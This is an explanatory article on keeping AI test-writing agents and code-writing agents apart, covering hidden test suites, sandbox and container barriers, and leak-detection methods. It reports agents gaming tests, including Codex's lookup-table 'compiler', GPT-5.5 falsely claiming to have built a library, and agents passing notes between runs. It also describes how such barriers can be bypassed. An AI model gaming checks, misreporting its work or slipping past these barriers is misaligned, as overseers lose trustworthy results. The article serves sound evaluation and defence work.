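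To confirm that some demos did not use the library, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for a function and reran the tests. The score did not change in any of the 12 cases where the library had working code that the demo ignored. For instance, one GPT-5.5 program still passed all 29 resizing tests, whereas a Claude program whose demo used the library dropped from 29 passes to 17. In another attempt, GPT-5.5 wrote everything in one 1,758-line file with no library, passed 221 tests and reported that it had implemented sorting, selection and resizing.

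The evaluation gap would not reveal this failure if the hidden tests were more browser tests of the same kind, because the table on the demo page did behave correctly. The user had requested a library, and none of the 222 tests checked whether the behaviour came from one. Claude also omitted other work that the tests did not check. It wrote 10 or 11 files of its own unit tests in each attempt without the suite, but none in its six attempts with it.

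The comparison does not isolate the effect of test names, because the agents received either no results or a named verdict for each test. Some names contained expected values, such as "cell height is 34px". The agents could also look up these values in the original code, so they mainly learned from the names which values the suite would check. One reasoning summary from GPT-5.5 included the aim to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Ma and colleagues suggest several follow-ups, including one that reports only counts, but nobody has repeated the experiment with neutral names or a single verdict.

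Other differences between the groups also call for caution. The agents with tests also received the original's demo pages, and they had to build a demo to run the suite, which gave them another place to put the code. The six agents without tests built no demo, so the researchers wrote one for each library and connected the two. The zeros in the first column therefore mostly show that the libraries contained the functions, not that these agents would have used them properly. Even so, an agent that was supposed to deliver a library and didn't has failed at the task, whatever the other agents did.

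Claude had four detached functions without the warning and none with it, so the warning may have helped. GPT-5.5 ignored the warning in both attempts in which it ran the suite. With three attempts per condition, these differences are only suggestive.

### Visible and hidden results in SpecBench

A second, hidden test suite can directly measure how much the visible results overstate a program's quality. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used one for 30 large programming tasks, from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could read and run the visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined the features. For a database, separate visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test would check all three in one query.

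Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 still had an evaluation gap of roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised the rounds of revision. The gap tended to grow with program size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. At the 90th percentile, the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

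The most extreme case was a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" then looked up the input and printed the stored answer. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the table because it had the higher visible score. The agent could build the table only because it could read the test inputs, which a single verdict would not have revealed.

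Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find columns from a joined table.

Zhao and colleagues go too far in interpreting any positive gap as a sign that the agent has optimised for the visible tests, because combining features is harder than implementing them one by one. Their own data show that a program can have a considerable gap without having been fitted to those tests. They ran the same compiler tests on Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had never used SpecBench's visible tests, yet it passed 97.8 per cent of them and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. Almost all of the 14.5-point gap came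 from invalid C programs that the compiler should have rejected. The median gap for one group of autonomous agents on this task was much larger, at 55 points, but a single compiler is not enough to say how much of that came from fitting.

More rounds did not reliably close the gap, and for several agents it grew late in the search. An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, shows the trend more clearly. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors and received a speed measurement after each of 100 steps. The researchers then checked whether the improved programs also sped up the training of a complete model. The gap between the share of tasks with a measured improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

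A more thorough visible suite sometimes helps. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap for one database fell from 35 to 9 points. But the gap rose by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Extra tests help if the agent can write the missing code but has had no sign that it is missing. They also give the implementer more tests to fit its code to, so the hidden suite is still necessary.

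### When visible tests help

The implementer ought to have some of the information in tests. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this as part of *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, a study of long projects. They took 280 sequences of 20 consecutive changes from 140 open-source Python projects and asked agents to make the changes one after another, each in a fresh conversation. Hidden tests checked every change.

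In one comparison, an agent had to make the next change to a repository whose earlier changes were all correct. The repository included the developers' tests for the earlier changes in some runs but not in others, and the tests for the new change were always hidden. Seeing the earlier tests raised the success rates of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points. The gain was about the same whether the agent or the original developers had written the earlier code. Both models already succeeded on about 93 to 95 per cent of changes without the earlier tests, so the tests probably removed more than half of the remaining failures. Two other models were also compared, but the technical conditions differed between their runs, so changes in their success rates cannot be attributed to the tests. One of them, GLM-5.2, did worse when the earlier tests were visible.

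Cuadron and Gupta give two explanations for the improvement. First, the old tests serve as regression tests. In the main experiment, where all tests were hidden, one request had GPT-5.6 add three functions that could each register a command on their own. The next request was to make the functions work in combination. In its new conversation, the agent read the history, concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and made a change that stopped the functions from working individually. Its own checks passed, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed. If those tests had been in the repository, running them would have exposed the mistake.

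Second, the old tests reveal interface details, such as the names, arguments and conventions that the next hidden tests will also use. This leak is often harmless. If the shop's hidden tests call `shipping_fee(total, address)` and the specification omits the second argument, an implementer whose shipping rule is correct may still fail every test. The implementer should not have to guess the interface from old tests. The specification can state it, and the tests can then check the behaviour.

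The comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations, but it does show that old tests can be made visible without weakening the new ones, because the agents improved on tests they had never seen. A team can therefore give the implementer the tests for finished work and hide only those for the current change. In the shop example, the implementer could see that a 60-euro order must still cost 5 euros to ship, while the tests for island deliveries stay hidden.

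### What it costs to withhold feedback

Without feedback from hidden tests, an implementer often does not know that something is wrong. In Cuadron and Gupta's full experiment, ten models completed an average of 51 per cent of the 20-change sequences and regularly reported failed changes as finished. Reviewing did not solve this, since the models judged finished implementations correctly only 53 per cent of the time.

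Even a single verdict helped. When five models received only the message that verification had failed, they repaired 29 to 45 per cent of the failed changes in one round. Starting a new conversation without the message did not help, so the improvement came from the verdict. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, repeating the bare message over as many as eight rounds raised the share from about 30 per cent to between 54 and 59 per cent, but hardly any of the gain came after the fourth round. Naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of the bare message. (The paper's introduction gives lower figures for one round, a tenth to a third of failed changes with the bare message and a quarter to a half with the names.)

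In these experiments, the same hidden tests supplied the message and decided whether the repair had worked, so the agents could have fitted their code to them. This is unlikely with the bare message, because eight verdicts carry at most eight bits. The next change had its own tests, which provide a partial check. It failed in 3 to 12 per cent of cases after a successful repair and in 23 to 31 per cent after an unrepaired failure. The repaired cases may have been easier, but the difference suggests that most of the repairs were real. Nobody ran another hidden suite to see how many of the repairs made with the test names worked on other inputs.

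Feedback can also lead an agent to break working code. When Cuadron and Gupta sent the bare message after every failed change, the average completion rate rose from 51 to 59 per cent, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. But the share of sequences in which a previously passing test broke also rose, by 3 to 9 points, perhaps because agents that knew only that something was wrong changed correct code.

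Occasional false alarms did much less damage. In a separate experiment on 100 sequences, rejecting one correct change in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, because the agents nearly always left the code working. A few wrong rejections from a tester that writes false oracles are therefore tolerable if the message does not tell the implementer what to change. A failure log with a wrong expected value is more dangerous, because the implementer may change correct code to match it.

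A sensible arrangement gives the implementer readable test names and full failure logs for a visible suite. It also lets the implementer run a hidden suite a few times, with each run returning only a single verdict for the whole suite. If the implementer still cannot find the fault, the tester can disclose one counterexample. Sion and April allow only counterexamples in their framework, and a later section compares that rule with the one in the coder and tester experiment on FEM-Bench. This all assumes that the implementer cannot open the hidden tests. The next section describes the technical barriers needed to prevent that.

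Once the implementer has seen a counterexample, passing that case is no longer good evidence that the program follows the rule, so the test belongs in the visible suite. The tester then needs a new hidden test of the same rule with a different input. If the tester has reported that the program charges the wrong fee for Crete, it can test Rhodes next, and a program that only added a condition for Crete will fail.

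## Enforcing a barrier and checking that it held

A hidden test for deliveries to Rhodes stays hidden only if the implementer cannot open the file that contains it. Likewise, the tester must not be able to open the code that contains the line `total > 100`. Both agents often run on one computer, with tools for searching and opening files, so a rule about which files each may read needs a mechanism to enforce it.

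### Five levels of enforcement

| Barrier | What it stops | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to look | deliberate reading by an agent that obeys | every technical route, including accidental reading |
| No file-reading tool | reading through that tool | the shell, search results and messages from other agents |
| Path permissions | reading the listed files by the routes the rule covers | other routes, and copies of the same information elsewhere |
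| A separate filesystem or container | reading any file that is not inside it | network services, shared folders and messages |
| A separate process that alone exchanges approved artefacts | all contact except through those artefacts | whatever the artefacts contain, and faults in the process itself |

Telling an agent not to read a file is easy, and an agent that doesn't need the file may well comply. But Anthropic notes that instructions only shape what Claude tries to do and don't change what Claude Code allows. An agent can also break the rule by accident, for example when a search for `shipping_fee` prints part of the function.

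Removing the file-reading tool works only if no other tool can read files. An agent with a shell can still print the file, and Claude Code normally runs simple reading and searching commands without asking the user. Anthropic also warns that a subagent without the editing tools can still change files through the shell. Giving a subagent persistent memory can also restore a removed tool, because Claude Code then automatically enables the subagent's tools for reading and writing files.

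Path permissions block certain files but leave the tools in place. The University of Vermont points out in its guidance on Claude Code that the built-in file tools and the shell can reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. A rule that blocks shell commands by their wording is especially weak, because a differently worded command can run the same program. An operating-system sandbox is stronger because, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, it restricts the running command and every process that command starts, however the agent worded it. Claude Code adds the path rules for its file tools to the sandbox, so one rule can cover both the file tools and the shell.

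However, this sandbox is off by default, and its standard settings mainly prevent damage. They limit writing to the working directory but let commands read almost the whole computer, so the user has to block reading explicitly. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. A user who relies on the sandbox as an information barrier should change that setting so that Claude Code refuses to start.

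Path permissions cause two practical problems for a tester. First, subagents inherit the main conversation's permission rules, so a rule that hides `fees.py` from the tester also hides it from an implementer in the same session. Separate sessions with separate settings avoid this. Second, a test has to load the code it checks. If the operating system blocks every process the tester starts from reading `fees.py`, the tests cannot run there. If it allows those processes to read the file, the tester can use one to print it.

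A container, which gives a program its own set of files, solves both problems if the tests run in a different container from the one where the tester writes them. The tester's container then doesn't include the implementation, but the implementation can still leak through anything the containers share. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations that passed notes between runs through a package mirror, a server for downloading software libraries. The agents had permission to use the mirror, so a stronger container would not have stopped them.

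Under the strictest barrier, the two agents share no files, network or conversation. A separate program gives the tester the specification and the function's name and arguments, collects the finished tests, runs them elsewhere and returns only what the rules allow. As with the orchestrator's briefs, ordinary code is safer for this job than a language model. The approved artefacts can still leak information. For example, if someone copied "free above 100" from the implementer's docstring into the specification, the program will pass it to the tester.

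### Hidden tests on a separate volume

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) describes a barrier that keeps tests from an implementer. The tester is an agent called TestSmith. The implementer, PromptSmith, writes the prompt and tool descriptions for another agent, such as one that answers customer-service requests, rather than ordinary code.

TestSmith reads the specification and writes the tests before PromptSmith starts. It may include an expectation only if it can cite the clause that requires it. For each branch of the specification's decision tree, the main test is visible, while variants such as reworded requests and boundary cases stay hidden. Hidden tests make up 30 to 60 per cent of the total.

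PromptSmith then works in a container that can access the visible tests but not the storage volume with the hidden ones. It can run the visible tests but not change them, and it can write only to the folder for the finished prompt. It revises the prompt until all visible tests pass or it has used up its six rounds. A different container runs the hidden tests only after these revisions end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled all the roles in Rehan's experiment, but in separate invocations with access to different files.

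In 11 of 12 runs with the original specifications, PromptSmith passed all the visible tests, and the resulting agents passed an average of 97.3 per cent of the hidden ones. After Rehan changed the requirements, only 7 of 12 runs succeeded, and the resulting agents passed an average of 77.7 per cent of the hidden tests. The hidden tests therefore found many failures that the visible ones had missed. Rehan did not repeat the experiment without the barrier, so these figures can't be used to measure how much it helped. He acknowledges that hidden tests reduce gaming but don't eliminate it.

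PromptSmith still learns a lot about the hidden tests because many are variants of tests it can see. TestSmith also writes both sets, so if it misreads the specification, the error can appear in both. The barrier therefore prevents copying but does not make the hidden tests an independent reading of the specification.

The barrier has two more gaps when the method is in regular use. In what Rehan calls production mode, failing hidden tests become visible and PromptSmith tries again. This helps repair the agent, but those tests can no longer serve as a hidden check. Rehan also suggests that PromptSmith could report conflicting tests to a fresh TestSmith, which would receive only the specification and a summary of the failures. If PromptSmith writes that summary, it can pass on its own interpretation, just as an orchestrator can in a brief.

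### Separate authors for tests and reference code

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, needed a barrier in both directions between tester and implementer. Their benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks in which a user's requirements grow over several stages. Agents wrote the tests and a reference solution for every stage, and a test copied from the reference solution could have rejected other correct programs.

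The work starts with a contract, a detailed specification that the researchers freeze after an independent review. The test author and the reference author receive it, along with the original repository, the software environment and the plan of stages. The table lists the main rules for what each role may read.

| Role | May also read | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Test author and its critic | the tests and other files on their own side | no reference code, changes to it or results from running it |
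| Reference author and its critic | the reference code and other files on their own side | no tests, test data, expected values or test results |
| Adjudicator, which examines disagreements | structured results and summaries from both sides | no unrecorded transfer of one side's private work to the other |
| Human reviewer | the tests, the reference code and the records of running them | no unrecorded edits that bypass revision and revalidation |

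Separate workspaces, tool permissions and conversations enforce the boundary between the two authors, which by default use different families of models. The rules also cover execution results, so a test author cannot learn the reference program's behaviour by running it and then adjust the tests to match.

A controller program then runs the tests on the reference solution. The tests for a new requirement must fail on the previous stage's program and pass on the new one and all later ones. If they don't, reviewers first determine where the fault lies. A faulty test requires changes only on the test side, while a faulty reference solution requires rebuilding that stage and the later ones. If the contract is ambiguous, the researchers revise it and redo the work that depended on it. This rule prevents either author from settling a disagreement by adopting the other's interpretation.

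The contract lists the expected and forbidden outcomes for each requirement and a runnable check, so the reference author knows more about the likely tests than an implementer with a short specification would. An error in the contract also reaches both sides. The adjudicator and the human reviewers see results from both, so their comments could reveal one side's work to the other when they return a task for correction. The experiments by Feng and colleagues compare 12 models on the finished tasks and do not measure how much the separation improved the tests.

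### A judge outside the test environment

Hiding the test files is not enough if the implementer's code runs in the same process as the tests, because that code may be able to find the expected values there or falsify the result. SplitBench, by Houlamy and colleagues, therefore separates running a test from judging it. The system grades coding agents on benchmarks, but the shop example can illustrate the steps.

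1. The agent works in its own environment with only the public material. After it stops, SplitBench collects the files it changed in the permitted folders.
2. SplitBench copies these files into a clean version of the project, in a new evaluation environment without network access.
3. A trusted judge, which Houlamy and colleagues call the Oracle, supplies the test input, such as an order of 100 euros. A small program called an adapter runs the agent's code and returns the output, 5.
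4. SplitBench checks that the output has the permitted form and size. The judge compares it with the expected fee of 0, which never entered the evaluation environment.
5. SplitBench destroys the evaluation environment and starts a new one for the next case.

The agent receives no feedback, and only the person running the evaluation sees the result. Even if the agent's code takes control of the evaluation environment, falsely reporting that the test passed has no effect, because the judge checks only the returned value.

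Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1. SplitBench gave the same result as the original graders in 98.7 per cent of 1,374 comparisons. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to pass the tasks without solving them. In half the attempts it could read the grading code, but it could never read the answers, which were stored separately. Of 307 completed attempts, 64 passed, but none passed because of a flaw in SplitBench itself.

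In 47 of the 64 cases, the benchmark's own tests were too loose. Another 12 relied only on answers that were already public, and in three the agent's code produced acceptable outputs without the requested implementation. The remaining two came from mistakes in converting the tasks. One of these mistakes leaked the expected answer by leaving it in a comment in the judge's code, on the wrong side of the barrier.

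SplitBench also makes an exception for regression tests. In 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, it accepts the results from the project's own test runner, even though the agent's code could forge them. The judge still checks the values for the new feature, so a forged regression result alone cannot pass the task.

Applied to a tester and an implementer, this design keeps the expected values from leaking into the code. It does not stop the tester from reading the implementation before choosing those values. A team using this design for everyday development would also have to return some verdicts to the implementer.

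### Who controls the tester

A tester with its own container can still depend on the implementer. In Claude Code, the implementer may brief the tester from the same conversation in which it wrote the code, so it decides whether to test, what to ask for and what to do about a failure. Sion and April would say that the tester lacks managerial independence.

Even if every tester works from the specification alone, the rule for when to stop can select a test suite that misses a bug in the code. Suppose a tester finds the shop's bug in 70 per cent of runs. If the implementer's loop replaces the tester after each failure and accepts the first suite that passes, the faulty program gets through within three attempts with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a single attempt.

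An implementer may also be able to change the barrier itself. Claude Code stores a project's subagent definitions as files in the repository's `.claude` folder, and an edit takes effect the next time that subagent starts. Claude Code has safeguards for this folder but skips them if the user turns off permission prompts. Anthropic also says that if the user approves a background subagent's request for the rest of the session, the approval applies to the main conversation too.

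A program outside the implementer's control should start the tester after every relevant change, with a fixed brief and settings that the implementer cannot edit. It should keep all the results, including those from discarded test suites. Someone other than the implementer should decide whether to accept a failure. In SplitBench, the person running the evaluation has this control. In FeatureLoop, a controller runs the tests and human reviewers make the final decision.

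### Finding out whether something leaked

The easiest check is to search the log of an agent's actions for restricted file names and commands. A log of tool calls may miss a file that a script opened, so an operating system record is more complete. Checking is worthwhile even after careful preparation. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) turned off web search and tested agents on puzzles, mazes and command-line tasks in containers that could reach only approved network addresses. But a search tool remained available through another feature, and the logs showed attempts to use it in 15 of 8,424 task runs.

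Someone can also read the trajectory, the full record of an agent's messages and actions, as in the audit of Req2Test-Bench. This can reveal that an orchestrator's brief repeats the implementer's wording, which a search for file names would miss. Houlamy and colleagues keep a trusted record of every request to the model but treat the agent's own transcript as untrusted, because an agent could write something that misleads an automated reviewer. They recommend using such a review to inform a human decision, never to change the verdict automatically.

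Marker strings make copying easier to find. Rehan puts unique values, such as an invented social security number, into test data and checks whether they appear in an agent's answers. A developer can do the same with restricted files by putting a different marker in each of the source code, the commit message and the implementer's notes, then searching the tester's context and tests for all three. Finding a marker shows which route was open, but finding none proves little, since a tester can learn from a restricted file that shipping is free "above 100" without copying the marker next to it.

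A choice that the specification leaves open can survive paraphrasing better. If the shop's specification requires an error for negative totals but doesn't give the wording, the implementer might use an unusual message. If the tester then writes a test that requires exactly that message, it almost certainly learned the message from the implementation. The test is also a false oracle, because the specification doesn't require that wording.

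If an audit finds a leak, the affected tester's conversation, tests and notes all have to be discarded, and a tester with a fresh context has to start again. Deleting only the copied assertion isn't enough, because the tester may have used the same information to choose its other inputs. If the implementer has already changed its code to satisfy the contaminated tests, that code needs to be checked again.

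Feng and colleagues followed this procedure when a barrier failed in a separate part of their study. Agents had to predict a user's next request from the earlier ones, but an indexing error put the answer in nine of the 49 packets in one batch. They corrected the program that made the packets, gave the nine cases to a fresh annotator and checked all 49. In the first batch, they had relied on instructions about the reading order. By the third, they used separate packets and saved each prediction before revealing the answer, which makes accidental reading much harder.

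Replacing only the contaminated runs can bias a comparison. Rodionov argues this about technical failures. An agent that struggles runs longer and is more likely to be interrupted, so replacing only interrupted runs would remove difficult attempts and raise the average. Similarly, a tester that finds the specification confusing may be more likely to look at the code. After finding the search attempts, Rodionov excluded all five affected blocks, each a complete pass through a set of tasks, whether or not the searches had worked. He could not afford to rerun them, so five of his experimental conditions had two repetitions instead of three.

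### A worked swap test

Logs and markers show whether information was accessible, but not whether it changed the tests. The swap described at the start measures that effect directly. The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

A developer prepares a correct implementation of the shop's free-shipping rule and an incorrect one that uses `total > 100`, including the comments and reports that an implementer would write for each. The whole testing process then runs 40 times with each version, in random order. Every run starts with a fresh tester and a new brief from the orchestrator, and no notes carry over. A run counts as faulty if at least one assertion requires a fee of 5 for an order of exactly 100 euros.

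Suppose this happens in 3 of the 40 runs with the correct implementation and 21 of the 40 with the faulty one. The estimated leakage is the difference between the two shares:

21/40 − 3/40 = 52.5% − 7.5% = 45 percentage points.

The usual approximation for a 95 per cent interval gives a margin of

1.96 × √(0.525 × 0.475/40 + 0.075 × 0.925/40) ≈ 0.17,

or about 17 points either side. The interval runs from roughly 28 to 62 points, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference, although its exact size is uncertain. Halving the margin would take about four times as many runs.

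Some of the 45 points may come from the correct code helping the tester avoid a mistake, rather than from the faulty code causing one. A third group of 40 runs with no implementation can separate the two effects. If 8 of those runs (20 per cent) contained the faulty assertion, the faulty code would have added 32.5 points and the correct code would have removed 12.5. Both effects are leakage because they make the tests depend on the implementation.

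The test covers every route at once, including the orchestrator's brief, as long as the orchestrator runs again each time. If the developer reuses one brief for all 40 runs, the result applies only to that brief. To find the route of a leak, the developer can close a single channel, such as the commit messages, and repeat the comparison.

If the faulty assertion appears in 3 of 40 runs with each version, the estimated leakage is zero, but the margin of error is still about 12 percentage points either side. A leak that affects one run in ten could easily go unnoticed. The result also applies only to this bug, specification and model. Checking for missing island tests would require a separate swap, between implementations with and without the surcharge.

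A null result would not show that the barrier is secure either. The tester may have been able to open the source file but had no reason to, and a less clear specification could give it one. The estimate would also be zero if testers misread the rule on their own and the faulty assertion appeared in 21 runs with each version.

The same method can detect leaks in the other direction, from the hidden tests to the implementer. The developer keeps the specification and the visible tests fixed, changes only the hidden tests and checks whether the implementer's programs change. One hidden suite might test deliveries to Rhodes, and another might test deliveries to Corfu. If the programs written alongside the first suite handle Rhodes correctly more often than those written alongside the second, information about the hidden tests has reached the implementer.

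## How much of the code the tester should see

A container can keep all of the implementer's code from a tester, but a tester with no information about the program may be unable to write a test that runs. If the tester has the source, it may copy any bugs in it into the tests. Between these extremes, a tester can be told which function to call, or be allowed to run the program without reading its source.

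### Four degrees of access

| What the tester receives | What it gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification only | inputs and expected results that depend on the rule alone | it has to guess what to call, so its tests may crash |
| Specification and interface | tests that run | names and default values may reveal the implementer's reading |
| The same, with permission to run the program | early warning of mistakes in its own tests | it may copy expected results from the output |
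| Full source | inputs aimed at particular branches and constants | the code may determine both the inputs and the expected results |

A tester can work out from the specification alone that an order of exactly 100 euros should ship free. To turn this into an executable test, it also has to know that the function is named `shipping_fee` and takes the total in euros, not cents. If it guesses the name wrong, all its tests crash without checking the shipping rule.

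Showing the tester the interface, meaning the names, arguments and return types, solves this problem. It reveals little about the implementation if the interface was settled before the implementer started. When Qi and colleagues hid the production code around a function in Req2Test-Bench, the agents made more mistakes in calling functions, but they identified what to check almost as well as before. A good description of the interface can probably replace much of that code.

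A tester that can run the program can find a misspelled name or a badly constructed order, but it can also learn a great deal about the program without opening a file. If it calls `shipping_fee` with 99, 100 and 101 euros, it learns that the program charges 5 euros at 100, and 5 is then the easiest expected value to write down. To prevent this, the tester can record its expected values before the first run and change them later only by citing the specification. The test runner can also report only errors that occur before the assertion, and withhold both the output and the verdict. Hiding the output alone isn't enough, because if a test that expects 0 fails, the tester can infer that the program charged 5.

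The full source helps most with bugs that the specification gives no reason to suspect. Suppose the implementer saves each order's shipping fee to avoid calculating it twice, but forgets to update it when the customer changes the address. The specification doesn't mention saved fees, so a tester that has read only the specification may never check the fee twice for one order. A tester that has read the code will try changing the address from Athens to Crete. It can still take the expected fee of 12 euros from the specification, as long as it doesn't use the program's output as the expected result.

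### Detection with and without the code

Of the experiments covered here, the one by Sion and April comes closest to comparing these degrees of access. It used three services, each with ten written requirements. Sion and April wrote the first, which handles documents and payments, and seeded it with 14 faults. To avoid relying only on faults they designed themselves, they had Mistral Medium 3.5 write a room-booking service with 17 faults and Qwen 3.7-Plus write an equipment-loan service with 15.

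Claude Sonnet 5.5 implemented each service five times and wrote its own tests. All five conditions in the table started from these same 15 programs. In the two-phase conditions, the tester first wrote tests from the specification. After Sion and April froze these tests, the tester could read the code and add more.

| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected | Genuine false oracles | Extra tokens per program |
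|---|---|---|---|
| The implementer | 85.1% | 0.6% | none |
| Fresh tester, specification and class name | 90.6% | 1.9% | 67,000 |
| Fresh tester, specification and code | 93.7% | 1.0% | 76,000 |
| Fresh tester, both phases in order | 95.4% | 0.7% | 126,000 |
| Fresh tester from another provider, both phases in order | 85.1% | 2.3% | 70,000 |

The last tester was GPT-5.5, and the other testers used the implementer's model. Testers that read the code also received up to six mutants that their tests had missed, and could add tests to catch them. The 3.1-point gap between the second and third rows therefore reflects this extra help as well as access to the code.

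Before the main runs, Sion and April registered two hypotheses. The first was that the two-phase tester would detect more faults than the implementer's own tests. For each fault, they averaged detection over the five runs and compared the two sides. The two-phase tester did better on 11 faults, the implementer did better on one, and 34 were ties. If neither side were better overall, each of the 12 faults that weren't ties would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 26/4,096, or about 0.006. On the two services that other models had written, the count was 7 to 0 for the two-phase tester, but all seven faults came from the booking service.

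The second hypothesis was that the two-phase testers from different providers would differ, in either direction. The tester with the implementer's model did better on 13 faults, GPT-5.5 did better on none, and they tied on 33 (p = 0.0005 after correction for testing two hypotheses). The difference is clear for this one pair of models, but it could reflect the models' abilities rather than the change of provider.

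Neither hypothesis concerned access to the code, and the apparent benefit of access shrank when Sion and April corrected a mistake in their own software. It had called every test function without arguments, so tests that needed arguments crashed. Sion and April had excluded these tests from the detection figures, which put the separate testers at a disadvantage. They then ran the same tests properly, without asking any model for new ones. Out of 230 possible detections (46 faults in each of five runs), the implementer's tests now made 196, the specification-only tester 216, the tester with the code 219, the two-phase tester 221 and GPT-5.5 200. Both registered results still held, at 11 to 0 and 10 to 0, but the code and the mutants together now accounted for only three more detections than the specification alone.

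Access to the code may have had a greater effect on the questions testers asked. The specification of the documents service deliberately left five points open, including whether case is also ignored for letters outside basic English and whether the key that prevents double payments may be empty. The specification-only tester raised the first question in four of five runs and the second in three. The two-phase tester raised the first in three runs and the second in five. Neither the implementer nor the tester that had the code from the start ever raised either question. A tester that reads how the program handles an empty key can easily overlook that the specification doesn't cover the case. But Sion and April assign the reporting of ambiguities to the specification-only phase, so different instructions may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.5 also went through that phase and never raised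 either question.

Among the testers that used the implementer's model, those that read the code had fewer false oracles. Their rate may be misleadingly low, because a test that copies behaviour from the code counts as valid if the reference program shares that behaviour. The figures for GPT-5.5, which had the highest rate, suggest that testers may sometimes copy behaviour that the specification leaves open. The reference program failed 2.3 per cent of its tests, but none of its suites rejected the implementer's final program once the tests ran properly. The failing tests must therefore have required behaviour that the final program had and the reference lacked. GPT-5.5 may have copied this behaviour from the code in the second phase, or the implementer may have changed its program after a test failed.

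### Why correct programs cannot settle the question

All 15 programs passed every hidden test, so a tester that copied an expected value from the code would nearly always have copied the right one. The study therefore cannot show whether reading faulty code makes tests worse, and that risk is the main reason to hide the code. Konstantinou et al. and Huang et al. found that tests did get worse when the prompt included buggy code, but they used other models and simpler procedures, so the effect may differ for a tester like this one.

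The mutants could make the problem worse, because one mutant of the shop's faulty program implements the correct rule. A tester asked to catch that mutant can only do so by writing a test that requires the wrong fee of 5 at 100 euros. Asking the tester to catch mutants is harmless if the original program is correct.

Because the programs were correct, the rule for reporting failures also went largely untested. When a test fails, the implementer receives a counterexample that contains the input or series of requests, the observed behaviour and the guarantee it violates. It does not receive the test code, the general property behind the test or a proposed repair. The exchange lasts at most three rounds, and the implementer may reject a counterexample that contradicts the specification. Sion and April forbid the tester to propose repairs because doing so would make it a second implementer, with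 the same incentive to get the program to pass.

Since the programs were already correct, the experiment mainly tested how the implementer handles false alarms. It handled them well, and no program became incorrect. In one run, the implementer worked out that the tests were crashing because they were run without their arguments, and it left its program unchanged. Finding out whether counterexamples lead to real repairs or only to special-case code would require repeating the study with programs that contain bugs.

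### A tester that runs the program without its source

Hamdi and colleagues tried the third degree of access on the 17 finite element tasks in FEM-Bench, where many of the programs did start out wrong. A coder wrote each program, and a tester in a separate conversation wrote tests from the same specification. The tester could call a compiled version of the program any number of times but did not receive the source code. Its tests carried over from one version of the program to the next unless it rewrote or removed them. Only the tester could approve the final program, and only when all the tests passed.

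After each version, the coder received the names of the failing tests and the tester's written feedback, but not the test files or full logs. The feedback could describe the discrepancy, suggest a cause and propose a fix, which is much more than Sion and April's rule allows. Under their rule, the shop's implementer would learn that an order of 100 euros cost 5 euros to ship, contrary to the free-shipping guarantee. The tester on FEM-Bench could add that the comparison probably needs to include 100.

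More detailed feedback makes it easier for the coder to fit its program to the tests, but the benchmark evaluated the final programs on its own inputs. Of the 170 programs, 154 passed, so most were not merely fitted to the tester's tests. Nobody has run the same tasks with counterexamples alone, so it isn't known how much the explanations helped.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each took both roles. The main measure was Pass³, the probability that three attempts at the same task all succeed. If a task has c successes in five attempts, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of three that contain only successes,

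Pass³ = C(c, 3) / C(5, 3),

averaged over the 17 tasks. Here C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from n. Three successes in five attempts give 1/10, or 10 per cent, so the measure heavily penalises occasional failures. In the table, "single answer" means that the model wrote the program in one response, without running it.

| Configuration | Successful attempts out of 85 | Pass³ |
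|---|---|---|
| Astra, single answer | 70 | 68.8% |
| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 79 | 88.8% |
| Fable, single answer | 74 | 79.4% |
| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 75 | 84.7% |

Astra clearly did better with a tester, but Fable gained only one successful attempt. Its Pass³ rose by 5.3 points mainly because its failures were concentrated in three tasks instead of four. Fable's probability of at least one success in three attempts fell slightly, from 93.5 to 91.8 per cent.

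Even Astra's improvement may not come from the separation of roles. With a tester, the coder could also run and revise its program, used more computation and had help from a second model. Hamdi and colleagues did not run either model as a single agent with the same tools for comparison. Other models improved a great deal without a separate tester. GPT-5.6 Sol's Pass³ rose from 52.4 per cent with a single answer to 72.4 per cent as a single agent in OpenHands, a general-purpose framework for coding agents. Astra gained the same 20 points, but agents in OpenHands had internet access, which the coder and tester did not. Two other models gained nothing from working as single agents, so it is hard to guess what Astra would have done alone. Hamdi and colleagues call their coder and tester experiment exploratory, and recommend repeating it against single agents given the same amount of computation.

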